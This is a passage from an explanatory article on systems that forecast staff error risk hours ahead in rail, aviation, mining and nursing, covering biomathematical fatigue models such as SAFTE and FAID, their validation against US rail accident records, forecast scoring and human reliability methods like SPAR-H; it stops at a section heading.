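# Early warning systems that forecast the risk of human error hours ahead

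## What these systems forecast and who uses the forecast

An early warning system for human error estimates when staff are more likely than usual to make a serious mistake, and warns someone who still has time to act. It relies mostly on information the employer already has, such as rosters, staffing levels and planned tasks, and sometimes on sleep data from a wristband. People in air traffic control, rail, mining, hospitals and hazardous laboratories use or advocate these systems.

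For example, a supervisor in a rail control centre might open the night's forecast at 22:00 and see a red band on one of four signalling positions from 03:00 to 05:00. The signaller there slept badly during the day and at 03:30 has to hand a stretch of track over to a maintenance crew, when a slip could send a train towards people on the line. The supervisor has five hours to swap the signaller with a better-rested colleague, bring the handover forward to 01:00, or call someone in, but most of these options would be gone by 03:25.

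The hours in the example are realistic. The review *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* places the body clock's low point typically between 02:00 and 05:00. Talebi, Rogers and Drews (2026) gave smartwatch reaction tests to 46 haul-truck operators at three mines and found responses about 30 milliseconds slower on average between those hours. This small difference doesn't reflect the lapses of attention a supervisor would fear most, because the researchers excluded every response slower than 1,250 milliseconds as a likely lapse.

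An *operational error* is a mistake by staff during live work that breaches a safety requirement. Older US air traffic control documents use the term more narrowly. In *Prediction and Classification of Operational Errors and Routine Operations*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Pfleiderer and Manning (2007) use it to mean a violation of the minimum distance between aircraft. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found no universal definition of human error. Tying operational error to a written requirement helps people agree on which events to count, which they must do before they can check a forecast.

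An *error-risk forecast* estimates, as a probability or score, the risk of an operational error by a given person or team, or at a given place, during a stated future period. The *lead time* is the time between the warning and the period of raised risk, which is five hours in the example. The supervisor is a *human in the loop* who receives the system's advice, decides what to do and acts.

### The chain from data to record

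The process starts with data on who is working each position, how they slept, how many hours they have worked, and what traffic and engineering work are expected that night. A model uses the data to produce a forecast for each position and hour. When a forecast rises above a threshold that managers have already chosen, the system sends a warning to a recipient, in this case the supervisor. The recipient then makes a decision, which may be to lower the risk through a protective action, here the swap or the earlier handover. The final step is a record, which should include the forecast, the warning, what the recipient did and whether an error followed.

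Any part of the system can fail while the others work. An accurate forecast is of little use if the supervisor has no spare staff, or has enough staff but no longer reads the warnings.

Fatigue Science sells *ReadiSupervise* to mines and other heavy industry. It gives supervisors an hour-by-hour fatigue forecast for each crew member at the start of the shift, then sends a phone alert an hour before anyone's predicted fatigue becomes critical. The supervisor can log the response with one tap. According to the vendor, the log includes the worker's fatigue data, name, date and optional notes. The vendor does not mention recording whether an error followed, so a site that wanted to know how often its warnings were right would have to record errors itself.

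*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for hospital rostering that forecasts care demand and staff absences for the next 30 days. The prototype suggests changes to single shifts, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift looks overstaffed, and the planner accepts or declines each suggestion. The nurses and planners who tried it often misinterpreted the ranges that showed how uncertain the forecast was. *A Fatigue Risk Management System Dashboard for High-Risk Occupational Settings* (Nartey, Park and colleagues) reports that many fatigue systems in oil and gas do not give supervisors enough information to make decisions.

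### Errors, conditions and harms

A warning such as the red band at 22:00 could forecast an error, a condition that makes errors more likely, or a harm that staff are supposed to prevent. People often confuse the three. The systematic review *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* includes nursing studies of each. One used electronic medication records to find the workload factors behind near-miss medication errors. Another predicted burnout among nurses, which is a condition. A third estimated patients' risk of pressure injuries (bedsores), which are a harm.

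A forecast that a worker will be fatigued at 04:00 is correct if the worker is exhausted then, even if they make no mistake. According to the review *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables*, fatigue models typically don't account for the task. The same score can therefore describe someone watching a quiet screen and someone handing over live track. Validating a fatigue forecast shows that it predicts tiredness, but separate evidence is needed to link it to errors.

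The recipient's response should depend on what the system forecasts. A high bedsore score usually reflects the patient's frailty and immobility, and the sensible response is to turn the patient more often. The score does not measure the nurse's risk of making an error. A high forecast of medication error for the same ward at the same hour calls for a different response, perhaps a second check on the drug round.

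Research titles can also be confusing because "prediction" sometimes means sorting past events into groups. Pfleiderer and Manning trained a model on traffic data to distinguish routine intervals from those around controller errors, which ran from four minutes before each error to one minute after it. The model gave no warnings, but they hoped that the variables it identified could be used in tools that warn of riskier conditions in a sector, the block of airspace that a controller handles.

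### How to score a forecast

Suppose, using invented counts, that a system has produced forecasts for 1,000 two-hour periods and nobody acted on them. This example assumes no action because a protective action that works makes a correct warning look false.

| | Error followed | No error followed | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No warning | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| All periods | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

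The *base rate* is how often the error happens across all the periods: 10 in 1,000, or 1%. *Sensitivity* is the share of error periods that the system warned about, 8 of 10, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of error-free periods in which it stayed silent, 891 of 990, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of warnings that an error followed, 8 of 107, or about 7.5%. Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", and often combine the two in an F1 score:

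F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Because error-free periods are so common, a system can catch four in five errors and still be wrong in more than nine out of ten warnings. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often the warnings are wrong. The system in the table is right in 899 of 1,000 periods, while a system that never warned anyone would be right in 990.

All of these figures except the base rate change with the threshold, but the *AUC* (area under the curve) does not. It is the chance that a model scores a random error period above a random error-free one. The table's 10 error periods and 990 error-free periods form 9,900 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the error period has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

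A model can rank periods well by risk and still give misleading probabilities, so its *calibration* needs a separate check. About 5% of the periods with a forecast probability of 5% should contain an error. Halving every probability in a well-calibrated system would leave the AUC unchanged, but a supervisor who acts on anything above 5% would then miss periods with a true risk between 5% and 10%.

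Rodrigues and Creen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Risk Forecasting in Air Traffic Control*, addressed these questions separately. They reported an AUC of 0.93 for their best model, tested its calibration, and then worked out whether acting on its alerts would do more good than alerting always or never. This is a sound way to evaluate a forecast, but their data were synthetic, so the 0.93 measures how well the model recovered patterns the researchers had built into the data.

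Test sets can also make a model look better than it is by containing a far higher proportion of errors than real work does. Pfleiderer and Manning's model classified about 80% of cases correctly in a sample of 120 errors and 109 routine intervals. They note that a working sector has hundreds or possibly thousands of error-free hours for each error.

### What seconds, hours and weeks leave time for

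The shortest lead times come from sensors on or near the body. For *Towards pre-emptive physiological error classification within airborne environments*, McGuire, Greene and Moshfeghi (2026) recorded brain signals and eye movements from nine commercial pilots in a laboratory, in level flight and in manoeuvres at twice normal gravity. Their models classified errors up to 10 seconds ahead, with a peak F1 of 88.7% in the laboratory and 82.0% in flight. The in-flight result matters because it shows that the signal survives vibration and electrical noise in a real aircraft.

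These were probably not flying errors, however. *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (McGuire and Moshfeghi, 2025) describes what appears to be the same trial. A safety pilot flew the aircraft while the participant did tasks on a tablet, and an error meant misjudging a target or leaving an alert unacknowledged for five seconds. That earlier analysis detected errors around the moment they happened, in one-second windows, half of which contained an error. Its in-flight precision of 87.7% and recall of 84.4% imply false alarms in about 12% of error-free windows. Such a detector would raise about seven false alarms a minute if it ran every second on an ordinary flight.

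Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the lead time to 50 seconds for air traffic controllers in *Predicting separation errors of air traffic controllers through integrated sequence analysis*. Six retired controllers each worked three 25-minute sessions on a simulator of the airspace around Phoenix, Arizona. A webcam tracked head position, eyelids and facial expression, and the model combined these with the number of aircraft under control. It predicted, in five-second steps, whether the controller would be in breach of the required separation between aircraft. The predicted sequence matched what happened in 92.0% of cases at a lead time of 10 seconds and 82.4% at 50 seconds.

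Those figures also warrant caution. A third of the time steps in the simulator contained a separation error, whereas the FAA counted 4,394 such errors in 132 million flights in 2012, or about one in every 30,000. The simulator errors also lasted about 45 seconds each on average (the total error time divided by the roughly 200 errors), so many of the errors "predicted" 10 seconds ahead had probably already begun.

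Even a perfect version of either system would leave time for little more than an alarm. A pilot can recheck the panel in 10 seconds, and in 50 seconds a controller can turn an aircraft and a supervisor at the next desk might step in. Neither is enough time to find a replacement who is free, rested and qualified, and then brief them on the state of the work before they take over. With five hours' notice, a supervisor can arrange a replacement or change the work itself.

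Bringing in extra staff usually takes even longer. McMahon, Plate and colleagues forecast nursing workload on eight wards in Zürich 72 hours ahead because they judged a next-shift forecast impractical for staff planning (*Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload*, 2025). Their model had an average AUC of 0.79 for predicting whether a shift would need more, less or about the same nursing time as the current one. Railways plan further ahead. The British operator LNER staffs passenger assistance in stages, with a different group of people able to act at each stage (Sheehan and Timoshenko, *Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Passenger Assistance Demand for Rail Station Workforce Planning*, 2026).

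| Lead time | Forecast | Who can act | What there is time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | Pilot error (McGuire and colleagues) | The pilot | Responding to an alarm |
| 10 to 50 seconds | Separation error (Xiong and colleagues) | Controller or supervisor | A corrective instruction to an aircraft |
| An hour to a full shift | Critical fatigue (Fatigue Science) | Shift supervisor | A break, a swap, a change of task |
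| 3 days | Nursing workload (McMahon and colleagues) | Staff planners | Adding or moving staff |
| 2 to 4 weeks | Passenger demand (Sheehan and Timoshenko) | Roster clerks | Building the roster, managing leave, planning overtime |
| 8 to 12 weeks | Passenger demand (Sheehan and Timoshenko) | Resource planners | Recruitment |

More lead time is not always better, because less information is available further ahead. About 44% of LNER's assistance bookings arrive in the final week, after the roster clerks have finished, so station managers have to cover surges with overtime or by asking people to work on rest days. At 22:00, a system can use information about how a signaller slept, how long they will have been awake, who else is on shift and what work is planned for the night. But no sensor can detect the brain activity or glance that will precede a slip at 03:30, and the system cannot predict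 which train or instruction will be involved. Forecasts made hours ahead are therefore mostly forecasts of conditions, and the link between those conditions and error has still to be shown.

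## Forecasting error risk from sleep and working hours

A *biomathematical fatigue model* predicts a person's alertness at a given hour from the time of day and when they slept and woke. Most of these models combine three processes. The need for sleep builds while a person is awake, the body clock raises and lowers alertness over the day, and grogginess slows people for a while after they wake. *Fatigue Models for Applied Research in Warfighting* (Hursh, Redmond and colleagues, 2004) sets out the equations of SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness), a model developed from US military research. Fatigue Science uses SAFTE in its forecasts, and the Institutes for Behavior Resources, a research organisation in Baltimore, sells scheduling software based on it.

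### How SAFTE turns sleep into a score

A SAFTE score is a percentage of a person's rested performance, usually on the psychomotor vigilance test. In this test, a person watches a screen for five or ten minutes and responds as fast as possible whenever a signal appears. Researchers record the average reaction time, the speed (one divided by the reaction time) and the number of lapses, which are responses slower than 500 milliseconds. Someone with a score of 68 should react at about 68% of their rested speed, so a response that takes them 250 milliseconds when rested would take about 370.

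The model treats the capacity for mental work as a reservoir that holds 2,880 units when full. Each minute awake drains 0.5 units, or about 1% of the full capacity per hour. Sleep refills the reservoir at a rate S, in units per minute:

S = 0.0026564 × (2880 − R) − 0.55 × c

The reservoir refills faster when its current level, R, is lower and when the state of the body clock, c, favours sleep, up to a limit of 4.4 units a minute. If someone sleeps four hours a night, the reservoir therefore falls to a low but stable level within about a week. With two hours a night it never stabilises, because 120 minutes of sleep restore at most 528 units and 22 hours awake drain 660.

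The body clock is the sum of two waves, one with a 24-hour cycle and one with a 12-hour cycle:

c = cos(2π(T − 18)/24) + 0.5 × cos(4π(T − 21)/24)

T is the time of day in hours. With these constants, c peaks at 20:00 and reaches its lowest point, about −1.3, at 04:00.

Grogginess, which researchers call sleep inertia, takes up to five points off the score and fades over two hours:

I = −5 × exp(−0.04 × m/S)

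Here m is the number of minutes since waking and S is the refill rate at the moment of waking. Thirty minutes after waking, the loss is 1.5 points if the person was in light sleep (S = 1) and 3.4 points if they were in deep sleep (S = 3). This matters for anyone who naps during a shift or takes a call at home in the night.

The final score, E, adds the three parts:

E = 100 × R/2880 + c × (7 + 5 × (2880 − R)/2880) + I

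The bracket makes the body clock count for more when the reservoir is low, so a short night hurts most in the early morning.

Suppose a person wakes at 07:00 with a full reservoir and is still awake at 04:00, 21 hours later.

Reservoir: 2880 − (21 × 60 × 0.5) = 2250 units, or 78.1% of capacity

Body clock: c = −0.866 − 0.433 = −1.299

Clock effect: −1.299 × (7 + 5 × 0.219) = −10.5

Score: 78.1 − 10.5 + 0 = 67.6

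The same person would have scored 93.9 at 16:00. About half of the 26-point drop since then comes from the reservoir and the other half from the body clock.

### How firm the score is

The example gives 67.6 with the published constants, but a later rail report on SAFTE lists 70 for the same person at the same hour. The report's other figures for a rested person's first 22 hours awake are also about 3.5% higher than the equations give, which suggests the software rescales the result. This small difference could change whether a person falls below a cut-off of 70.

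The drain rate matters more. Hursh and colleagues based it on an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic through 72 hours without sleep, and performance fell by about 25% a day. When other volunteers slept between three and nine hours a night for a week, their reaction times implied half that drain rate. The researchers could not say whether the task or something else caused the difference. Halving the drain rate in the worked example raises the score from 68 to 79.

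The original equations also predicted that volunteers in the same week-long experiment who had slept three or five hours a night would return to normal after three full nights of recovery sleep, but the volunteers did not. The researchers added an equation that shrinks the reservoir's capacity during repeated short nights, and the revised model accounted for 94% of the variation in the group averages. The same data had prompted the revision, so fitting them was an easier test than predicting new data. *Modelling the Effectiveness of Fatigue Countermeasures in Rail Operations* (Sherry and Philbrick, 2017) later compared several models and found that none was very good at predicting performance on restricted sleep, which is typical of rail work.

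Anyone can run the original equations. *SAFTE-R*, from Institutes for Behavior Resources, is a free version for researchers. It lacks features of the commercial software that matter to employers, such as estimating sleep from a roster and adjusting the modelled body clock when someone changes from days to nights.

Cleator, Coutts and colleagues rebuilt the SAFTE fatigue model in *Fatigue, Alertness and Risk Prediction for Shift Workers* (2021), but they had to guess at its body-clock adjustment because the published account gives few details. They compared their version with Fatigue Science's results for 65 London tunnellers in two groups. The two versions differed by up to 58 minutes in the time that workers spent below a score of 70. Both put the tunnellers below 70 for more than half of a typical night shift, so a supervisor would learn little from a warning at that level beyond the fact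 that it was night.

### Where the sleep figures come from

A wristband can estimate when someone slept, but only afterwards. The software has to estimate sleep from the roster when it forecasts further ahead or covers staff who don't wear a wristband. The procedure in the US rail study set a normal bedtime of 22:00 and allowed up to eight hours of sleep a day. It generally ruled out sleep between noon and 20:00, when most people find it hard to sleep.

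These sleep estimates can be accurate on average but wrong on critical nights. A tool from Britain's Health and Safety Executive also estimates sleep from shift times. Cleator and colleagues compared its estimates with wristband records from 30 of the tunnellers, who worked seven 12-hour days, took four days off, worked seven 12-hour nights and then took three days off. The average sleep durations matched well, but the tool substantially overestimated how much the tunnellers slept when they switched from rest days to nights. It could therefore understate fatigue just as they started working nights.

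Models also usually assume that everyone starts the schedule well rested. A new parent or someone with a second job may already be short of sleep, and the roster doesn't show either circumstance.

### The US rail accidents

A score that predicts reaction time may not predict operational errors. *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules* (Hursh, Raslear and colleagues, 2008) tested the link between scores and errors using accident records from five US freight railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, paid for the study.

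The researchers collected the crews' work histories for the 30 days before 405 accidents that the railroads attributed to human factors and 1,015 that they attributed to track or equipment. They had no sleep records, so the software estimated sleep from the rosters. SAFTE then scored every half-hour of work, more than a million in all, and the moment of each accident. For each band of scores, the researchers calculated a risk ratio:

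Risk ratio = share of accidents in the band / share of working time in the band

A ratio of 1 means accidents were as common in that band as expected by chance. If crews spent 10% of their working time in a band but had 15% of their accidents there, the ratio would be 1.5.

Across six bands, the ratio for human-factors accidents rose steadily as scores fell, with a correlation of −0.93. For track and equipment accidents, the correlation was −0.14, not significantly different from zero. The next table shows how much working time and how many human-factors cases were at or below each score. A case is one crew member in one accident, and most accidents involved two crew members.

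| SAFTE score | Share of working time | Share of human-factors cases | Risk compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 42% | 35% | 16% lower |
| 90 or below | 58% | 65% | 11% higher |
| 80 or below | 35% | 40% | 14% higher |
| 70 or below | 19% | 23% | 21% higher |
| 60 or below | 7% | 10% | 39% higher |
| 50 or below | 2.7% | 4.5% | 65% higher |

The risk of human-factors accidents was above chance at every cut-off from 90 down. The researchers singled out 70 because at that level it was also reliably higher than the risk of other accidents.

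The track and equipment accidents serve as a control. They happen on the same railroads, to crews with similar rosters, but a rail breaks or a wheel fails regardless of how the driver slept. If low scores only coincided with busier lines or heavier trains, these accidents should also have been more common at low scores.

The control can't rule out every other explanation. Darkness might make signals harder to read without making rails more likely to break, and the railroads might be quicker to blame a crew for an accident at 04:00. The researchers acknowledged that some other factor linked to work schedules could explain the result.

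Two further findings support fatigue as at least part of the explanation. Time of day alone raised the risk of human-factors accidents by less than 20%, whereas the risk was 65% higher at the lowest scores, which also reflect lost sleep. Accidents at scores of 70 or below also included a disproportionate number of the mistakes expected from tired crews. For example, 12 of the 31 failures to obey a stop signal happened at those scores, about 1.6 times the expected number. The counts for individual mistakes were too small for a reliable test.

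The evidence is weaker for people who always work nights. A separate analysis of 161 such workers found no statistically reliable trend between score and accident risk, perhaps because there were so few of them. However, human factors accounted for 36% of their accidents, compared with 27% for other crews.

This test was not independent, because Hursh invented SAFTE and his institute now sells software based on it. However, FRA staff co-wrote the report, and the FRA made the accident data available for testing other models.

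### Why −0.93 does not identify the next error

The correlation of −0.93 describes six averages, each taken over many thousands of working hours, so it does not show how well the model can predict who will have an accident. Averaging removes the differences between people and between nights, which a supervisor needs to know about. The correlation also measures how closely the six points fit a line, not how much the risk rises.

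That rise was modest. The accident rate at scores of 50 or below was about twice the rate at scores above 90. If a crew member's normal chance of an accident on a shift were 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure), a 65% increase would make it about 1 in 60,000.

The table can be used to estimate how well SAFTE would have worked as a warning system. Warning at every score of 70 or below would have caught 23% of the human-factors cases, while warning at random for the same amount of time would have caught 19%. Across all six bands, the counts imply an AUC of about 0.54, barely better than guessing. The true figure could be slightly higher, because grouping scores into bands loses some detail. Still, a strong correlation across groups can go with a very weak forecast for individuals.

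Hursh and colleagues wrote in their rail report that they did not intend to validate roster-based models for judging the fatigue of individuals, because people's need for sleep varies widely and a roster does not record illness, family life or sleep disorders. Measured sleep might improve the forecast, but their study could not test that.

The same report estimates that lapses of attention are five times as frequent at a score of 70 as in a rested person, yet human-factors accidents were only 21% more common at scores of 70 or below. Most lapses probably cause no harm because no signal needs attention at that moment or because the other crew member notices. The score may therefore be better at predicting errors that never become accidents, but the railroads' accident records could not show this.

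*Flight Attendant Work/Rest Patterns, Alertness, and Performance Assessment* (Roma, Hursh and colleagues, 2012) cites a later analysis of 350 rail accidents. In that analysis, economic risk, calculated as the probability of an accident multiplied by its damage and casualty costs, was 500% higher at scores of 77 or below. If that holds up, forecasts could be worth more than the accident counts suggest. But accident costs vary widely, and a few expensive crashes could account for much of the increase.

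### The regulator's test and the FAID result

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) turned the rail study's method into a test for other models. Its *Criteria and Procedures for Validating Biomathematical Models of Human Performance and Fatigue* covers models that passenger railroads use to check train crews' schedules. A valid model must reproduce the known effects of the body clock, sleep loss, recovery sleep and sleep inertia on measures such as reaction time. It must also predict the risk of human-factors accidents in the FRA's database, and its scores must be unrelated to the risk of other accidents.

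For the accident test, the developer divides the model's scores into six bands, from "not fatigued" to "severely fatigued", and calculates the risk ratio in each. The correlation between score and risk ratio must be statistically significant for human-factors accidents but not for other accidents. With only six points, it has to exceed 0.811 to be significant. The developer then looks for a fatigue threshold, the score beyond which human-factors risk is reliably above both chance and the average risk of other accidents. For SAFTE the threshold was 70, and the FRA concluded that crews should spend less than 20% of their working time below it.

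Tabak and Raslear (2010), in *Procedures for Validation and Calibration of Human Fatigue Models*, applied the accident test to FAID (Fatigue Audit InterDyne), a rival model that at least two large US railroads were using. Their data came from a cleaned version of the same accident database. Higher FAID scores mean more fatigue. Scores for a standard nine-to-five week stay below 40, while scores for six consecutive 12-hour nights can exceed 120.

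FAID narrowly passed. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the risk of human-factors accidents, just above the required 0.811, and 0.77 with the risk of other accidents, just below it. The researchers therefore concluded that FAID predicted human-factors accidents but not other accidents.

That conclusion is hard to accept because the FRA's test wrongly treated the lack of a significant correlation as proof that there is no relationship. Two correlations this close, each from six points, are statistically indistinguishable. The risk of track and equipment accidents rose more steeply with FAID scores than the risk of human-factors accidents did. Whatever made broken rails more common at high FAID scores could also have made crew errors more common, and the control was meant to rule out that possibility.

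FAID also failed the next step, because the human-factors risk was not reliably above chance at any score. As a fallback, the FRA allowed the researchers to match FAID scores to SAFTE scores, which gave a FAID threshold of about 60. That threshold is therefore based on SAFTE's accident results rather than FAID's.

The matching showed that two accepted models can give very different estimates of the same person's fatigue. The average scores in each band were almost perfectly correlated (−0.99). But for SAFTE scores between 70 and 80, the matching FAID scores averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and ranged from low to high fatigue. Tabak and Raslear concluded that the variation was too large to convert an individual's score from one model to the other.

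### Flight attendants and reaction time

Roma and colleagues measured sleep, which the rail researchers had to estimate, but used reaction-time tests instead of accident records. They tracked the sleep of 178 US flight attendants with wristbands for three to four weeks and asked them to take a five-minute test before and after each working day and each sleep. This produced 10,659 usable tests.

The researchers compared each result with the SAFTE score for that half-hour. They expressed speed as a percentage of the person's typical best, based on the fastest tenth of that person's tests. When they averaged the results in five-point bands, the SAFTE score accounted for 88% of the variation in relative speed and 49% of the variation in lapses. For tests taken just before work, when a warning would be most useful, it accounted for only 53% of the variation in relative speed.

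These percentages are also averages across bands, so the same caution applies as for the rail correlation. The researchers claimed validity only for predictions about populations. The attendants took no tests while responsible for passengers, and nobody compared their scores with mistakes at work. This study supports a link from sleep to reaction speed, and the rail study supports, more weakly, a link from estimated fatigue to accidents. Neither study followed the same people from measured sleep to operational errors.

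### Fitting the model to one person

Two people who have been awake for 21 hours can perform very differently, so forecasters can adjust a model of the average person as they collect evidence about the individual. A few reaction-time tests may show which of the two copes badly.

*2B-Alert Web 2.0, an Open-Access Tool for Predicting Alertness* (Reifman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a free website from the US Army's 2B-Alert project that predicts reaction times from a sleep schedule and caffeine intake. The project's researchers have checked their models against data from nearly 1,200 participants in more than 50 laboratory and field studies. The website's forecast is for a typical person, so two people who enter the same schedule and caffeine intake get the same result.

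Bayesian forecasting can tailor the forecast to an individual. It begins with the average person's values for three traits: how fast sleep need builds, how strongly the body clock affects performance, and how well the person performs when rested. It also estimates how much sleep the person already lacks and where their body clock stands at the start. After each performance test, the method moves these values towards ones that would have predicted the result better. It moves them only part of the way, because one slow test may reflect only a brief dip in performance.

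A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the model predicts an average reaction time of 300 milliseconds for everyone at a certain hour. People typically differ from this by 40 milliseconds, and a single person's results vary by the same amount from test to test. The best estimate after n tests under the same conditions is:

Estimate = 300 + n/(n + 1) × (person's average − 300)

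If a worker's first result is 380 milliseconds, the estimate moves halfway there, from 300 to 340. If the average is still 380 after four tests, the estimate is 364. In practice, conditions change between tests, so the software has to determine whether a slow result reflects a lasting trait, a bad night's sleep or the time of day.

The same calculation could use other signs of alertness, such as eyelid movements in facial video, so that workers would not have to take the tests. A fair trial would compare the personal forecast with the average one on later results that neither had used, whichever signal is used. Reaction time is only a partial guide to errors, because someone who reacts slowly may also be careful, experienced or well supported by colleagues.

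Developers disagree about how much sleep history a forecast needs. Reifman and colleagues assume that sleep more than seven days ago has a negligible effect on near-future alertness. SAFTE's developers suspected that even a week of records might not be enough, because participants in the US military experiment recovered slowly. Models also differ on how quickly impairment builds. SAFTE's rail report equates 21 hours awake with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, while the 2B-Alert website gives 24 hours. Testing a person a few times can correct for some of this, but only for the conditions in which they took the tests.

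### Haul trucks and the missing number

A vendor of fatigue forecasts has reported a much stronger result than the rail study's. Over 2.1 million hours of haul-truck driving at three mines, microsleeps (involuntary sleeps lasting a few seconds) were 12 times as frequent when the vendor's system had forecast high fatigue. The vendor was evaluating its own product, but the result deserves attention because the sample is large and a microsleep at the wheel is far closer to an accident than a slow reaction on a test.

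But a rate 12 times higher does not reveal how many microsleeps the system would catch. That depends on how many hours it flagged. If p is the share of hours flagged, and the comparison is with all the other hours, then:

Share of microsleeps in flagged hours = 12p / (12p + 1 − p)

| Share of hours flagged | Share of all microsleeps in those hours |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 57% |
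| 20% | 75% |

If the system flagged only 1% of hours, it would miss 89% of microsleeps, so supervisors could not assume the other hours were safe. If it flagged 20%, it would catch three-quarters of microsleeps, but the mine would have to respond during one hour in five. If the comparison was only with the hours of lowest predicted fatigue, the flagged hours could contain a smaller share of microsleeps than the table suggests.

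A mine operator would also want to know how the forecast compares with a simple rule. Drivers are sleepier in the early morning, so flagging every hour between 02:00 and 05:00 would probably catch many microsleeps without a forecast. Applying that rule to the same 2.1 million hours, with the same number of hours flagged, would show how much the sleep data and the equations add.

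## Forecasting error risk from workload, staffing and the task

Forecasts based only on sleep and working hours leave out the work itself. Engineers estimated how working conditions affect error long before they had live data, using a family of methods called *human reliability analysis*. An analyst takes a typical error probability for a kind of task, then adjusts it for the conditions someone will work in.

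### A SPAR-H estimate

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk – Human Reliability Analysis) is a version developed for US nuclear power plants. It starts from one of two nominal error probabilities, which the reference page *SPAR-H* gives as 1 in 100 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and how to respond) and 1 in 1,000 for action (carrying out a known procedure).

The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and how the plant organises work. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for normal conditions, higher for worse ones and sometimes lower for better ones.

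Suppose an operator has to diagnose a fault at 04:00. Stress is high (×2), the fault is moderately complex (×2), and the operator is tired enough to count as having degraded fitness (×5). Everything else is normal.

Combined multiplier: 2 × 2 × 5 = 20

Simple estimate: 0.01 × 20 = 0.20

When three or more conditions are worse than normal, SPAR-H applies a correction. N is the nominal probability and C the combined multiplier:

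Error probability = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1) = 0.20 / 1.19 = 0.168

The tired operator has about a 17% chance of getting the diagnosis wrong. For a rested operator facing the same fault, only stress and complexity would count, and the estimate would be 4%. The correction makes a small difference here, but a combined multiplier of 500 would give an impossible probability of 5 without it and 0.83 with it.

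Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, adds two steps after this calculation. The analyst first adjusts for dependence, because someone who has made one mistake may be more likely to make the next, and then applies a minimum so the estimate can't become implausibly small.

The 17% is less exact than it looks. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traced the multipliers to sources such as an older handbook of error rates and, where those had no suitable figure, to expert judgement. Nobody counted how often tired, stressed operators misdiagnosed moderately complex faults. The estimate is also for a type of situation that an analyst imagined in advance, while a supervisor needs to know the risk on a particular night.

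### Live data and learned weights

A live forecast replaces the analyst's ratings with measurements, such as the number of aircraft in a sector or nurses on a ward, and updates the estimate as they change. Developers can also replace the expert multipliers with weights calculated from past errors. The simplest common method is *logistic regression*:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Here p is the probability of an error, each x is a measurement and each b is its weight. The constant b₀ sets the risk when every measurement is zero. The software finds the weights that make the recorded errors and error-free periods most probable.

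This is closer to SPAR-H than it looks. The odds of an error are its probability divided by the probability of no error, and the same formula can be written as:

p / (1 − p) = exp(b₀) × exp(b₁x₁) × exp(b₂x₂) × …

Logistic regression therefore multiplies the odds by a factor for each condition, as does SPAR-H's correction. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the multiplier of 20 raises them to 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or 16.8%.

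The main change is that the multipliers are learned from records. Learned weights can fit a particular workplace, and anyone with new records can check them. But they require enough recorded errors, and they reflect any difference between the records with errors and those without, even if it had nothing to do with error.

Logistic regression also assumes that each condition multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other conditions. In practice, losing one controller might matter far more in a storm than on a quiet night. *Gradient boosting* can represent this difference. The software starts with the same average risk for every period, then builds a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "Are more than 12 aircraft expected?" and "Is the sector short of staff?". The tree predicts where the first estimate was too high or too low, and the software adjusts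 the estimate by a fraction of the predicted correction. It then builds another tree for the mistakes that remain, and may repeat this hundreds of times.

A model that flexible can also fit random noise in the data. This is a serious problem when the record contains only a few dozen errors, because a handful of unusual nights can look like a general pattern.

### What the FAA learned from its own flawed study

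In the study described in section 1, Pfleiderer and Manning distinguished controller errors from routine traffic with 80% accuracy in Indianapolis's high-altitude sectors and 79% in its low-altitude ones, but two years later they called the study flawed.

In *Logistic Regression Analysis of Operational Errors and Routine Operations Using Sector Characteristics*, Pfleiderer, Scroggins and Manning (2009) noted that the errors dated from 2001 to 2003 but the routine traffic was from 2005. Any change between those periods could have helped the model distinguish the two groups.

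The other problem was *information leakage*, in which a model uses information that would not be available when someone needed the forecast. Controllers who notice aircraft getting too close tell pilots to turn, climb or descend. The 2007 study included these manoeuvres among its possible predictors, so the model could partly detect an error from the controller's attempt to prevent it.

For the new study, the researchers removed these last-minute manoeuvres and used only the five minutes before separation was lost. In high-altitude sectors, each heading change now multiplied the odds of an error by 1.36, down from 2.28. The low-altitude model no longer included heading changes. Overall accuracy was 79% for high-altitude sectors and 75% for low-altitude ones.

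The low-altitude model had three predictors and a constant of −1.94:

| Count in five minutes | Weight | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Flight paths that could cross in the next 10 minutes | 1.06 | 2.89 |
| Point-outs (alerting a neighbouring controller to an aircraft near or crossing their airspace) | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Handoffs (transferring an aircraft between controllers) | 0.17 | 1.19 |

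Take a quiet interval with three handoffs and nothing else, and a busy one with two crossing paths, one point-out and five handoffs.

Quiet: −1.94 + 3 × 0.17 = −1.43, so p = 19%

Busy: −1.94 + 2 × 1.06 + 0.45 + 5 × 0.17 = 1.48, so p = 81%

The 81% figure is valid only for the researchers' sample, in which half of the intervals preceded an error, but a supervisor who saw it would presumably act at once.

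### Why a balanced sample flatters the model

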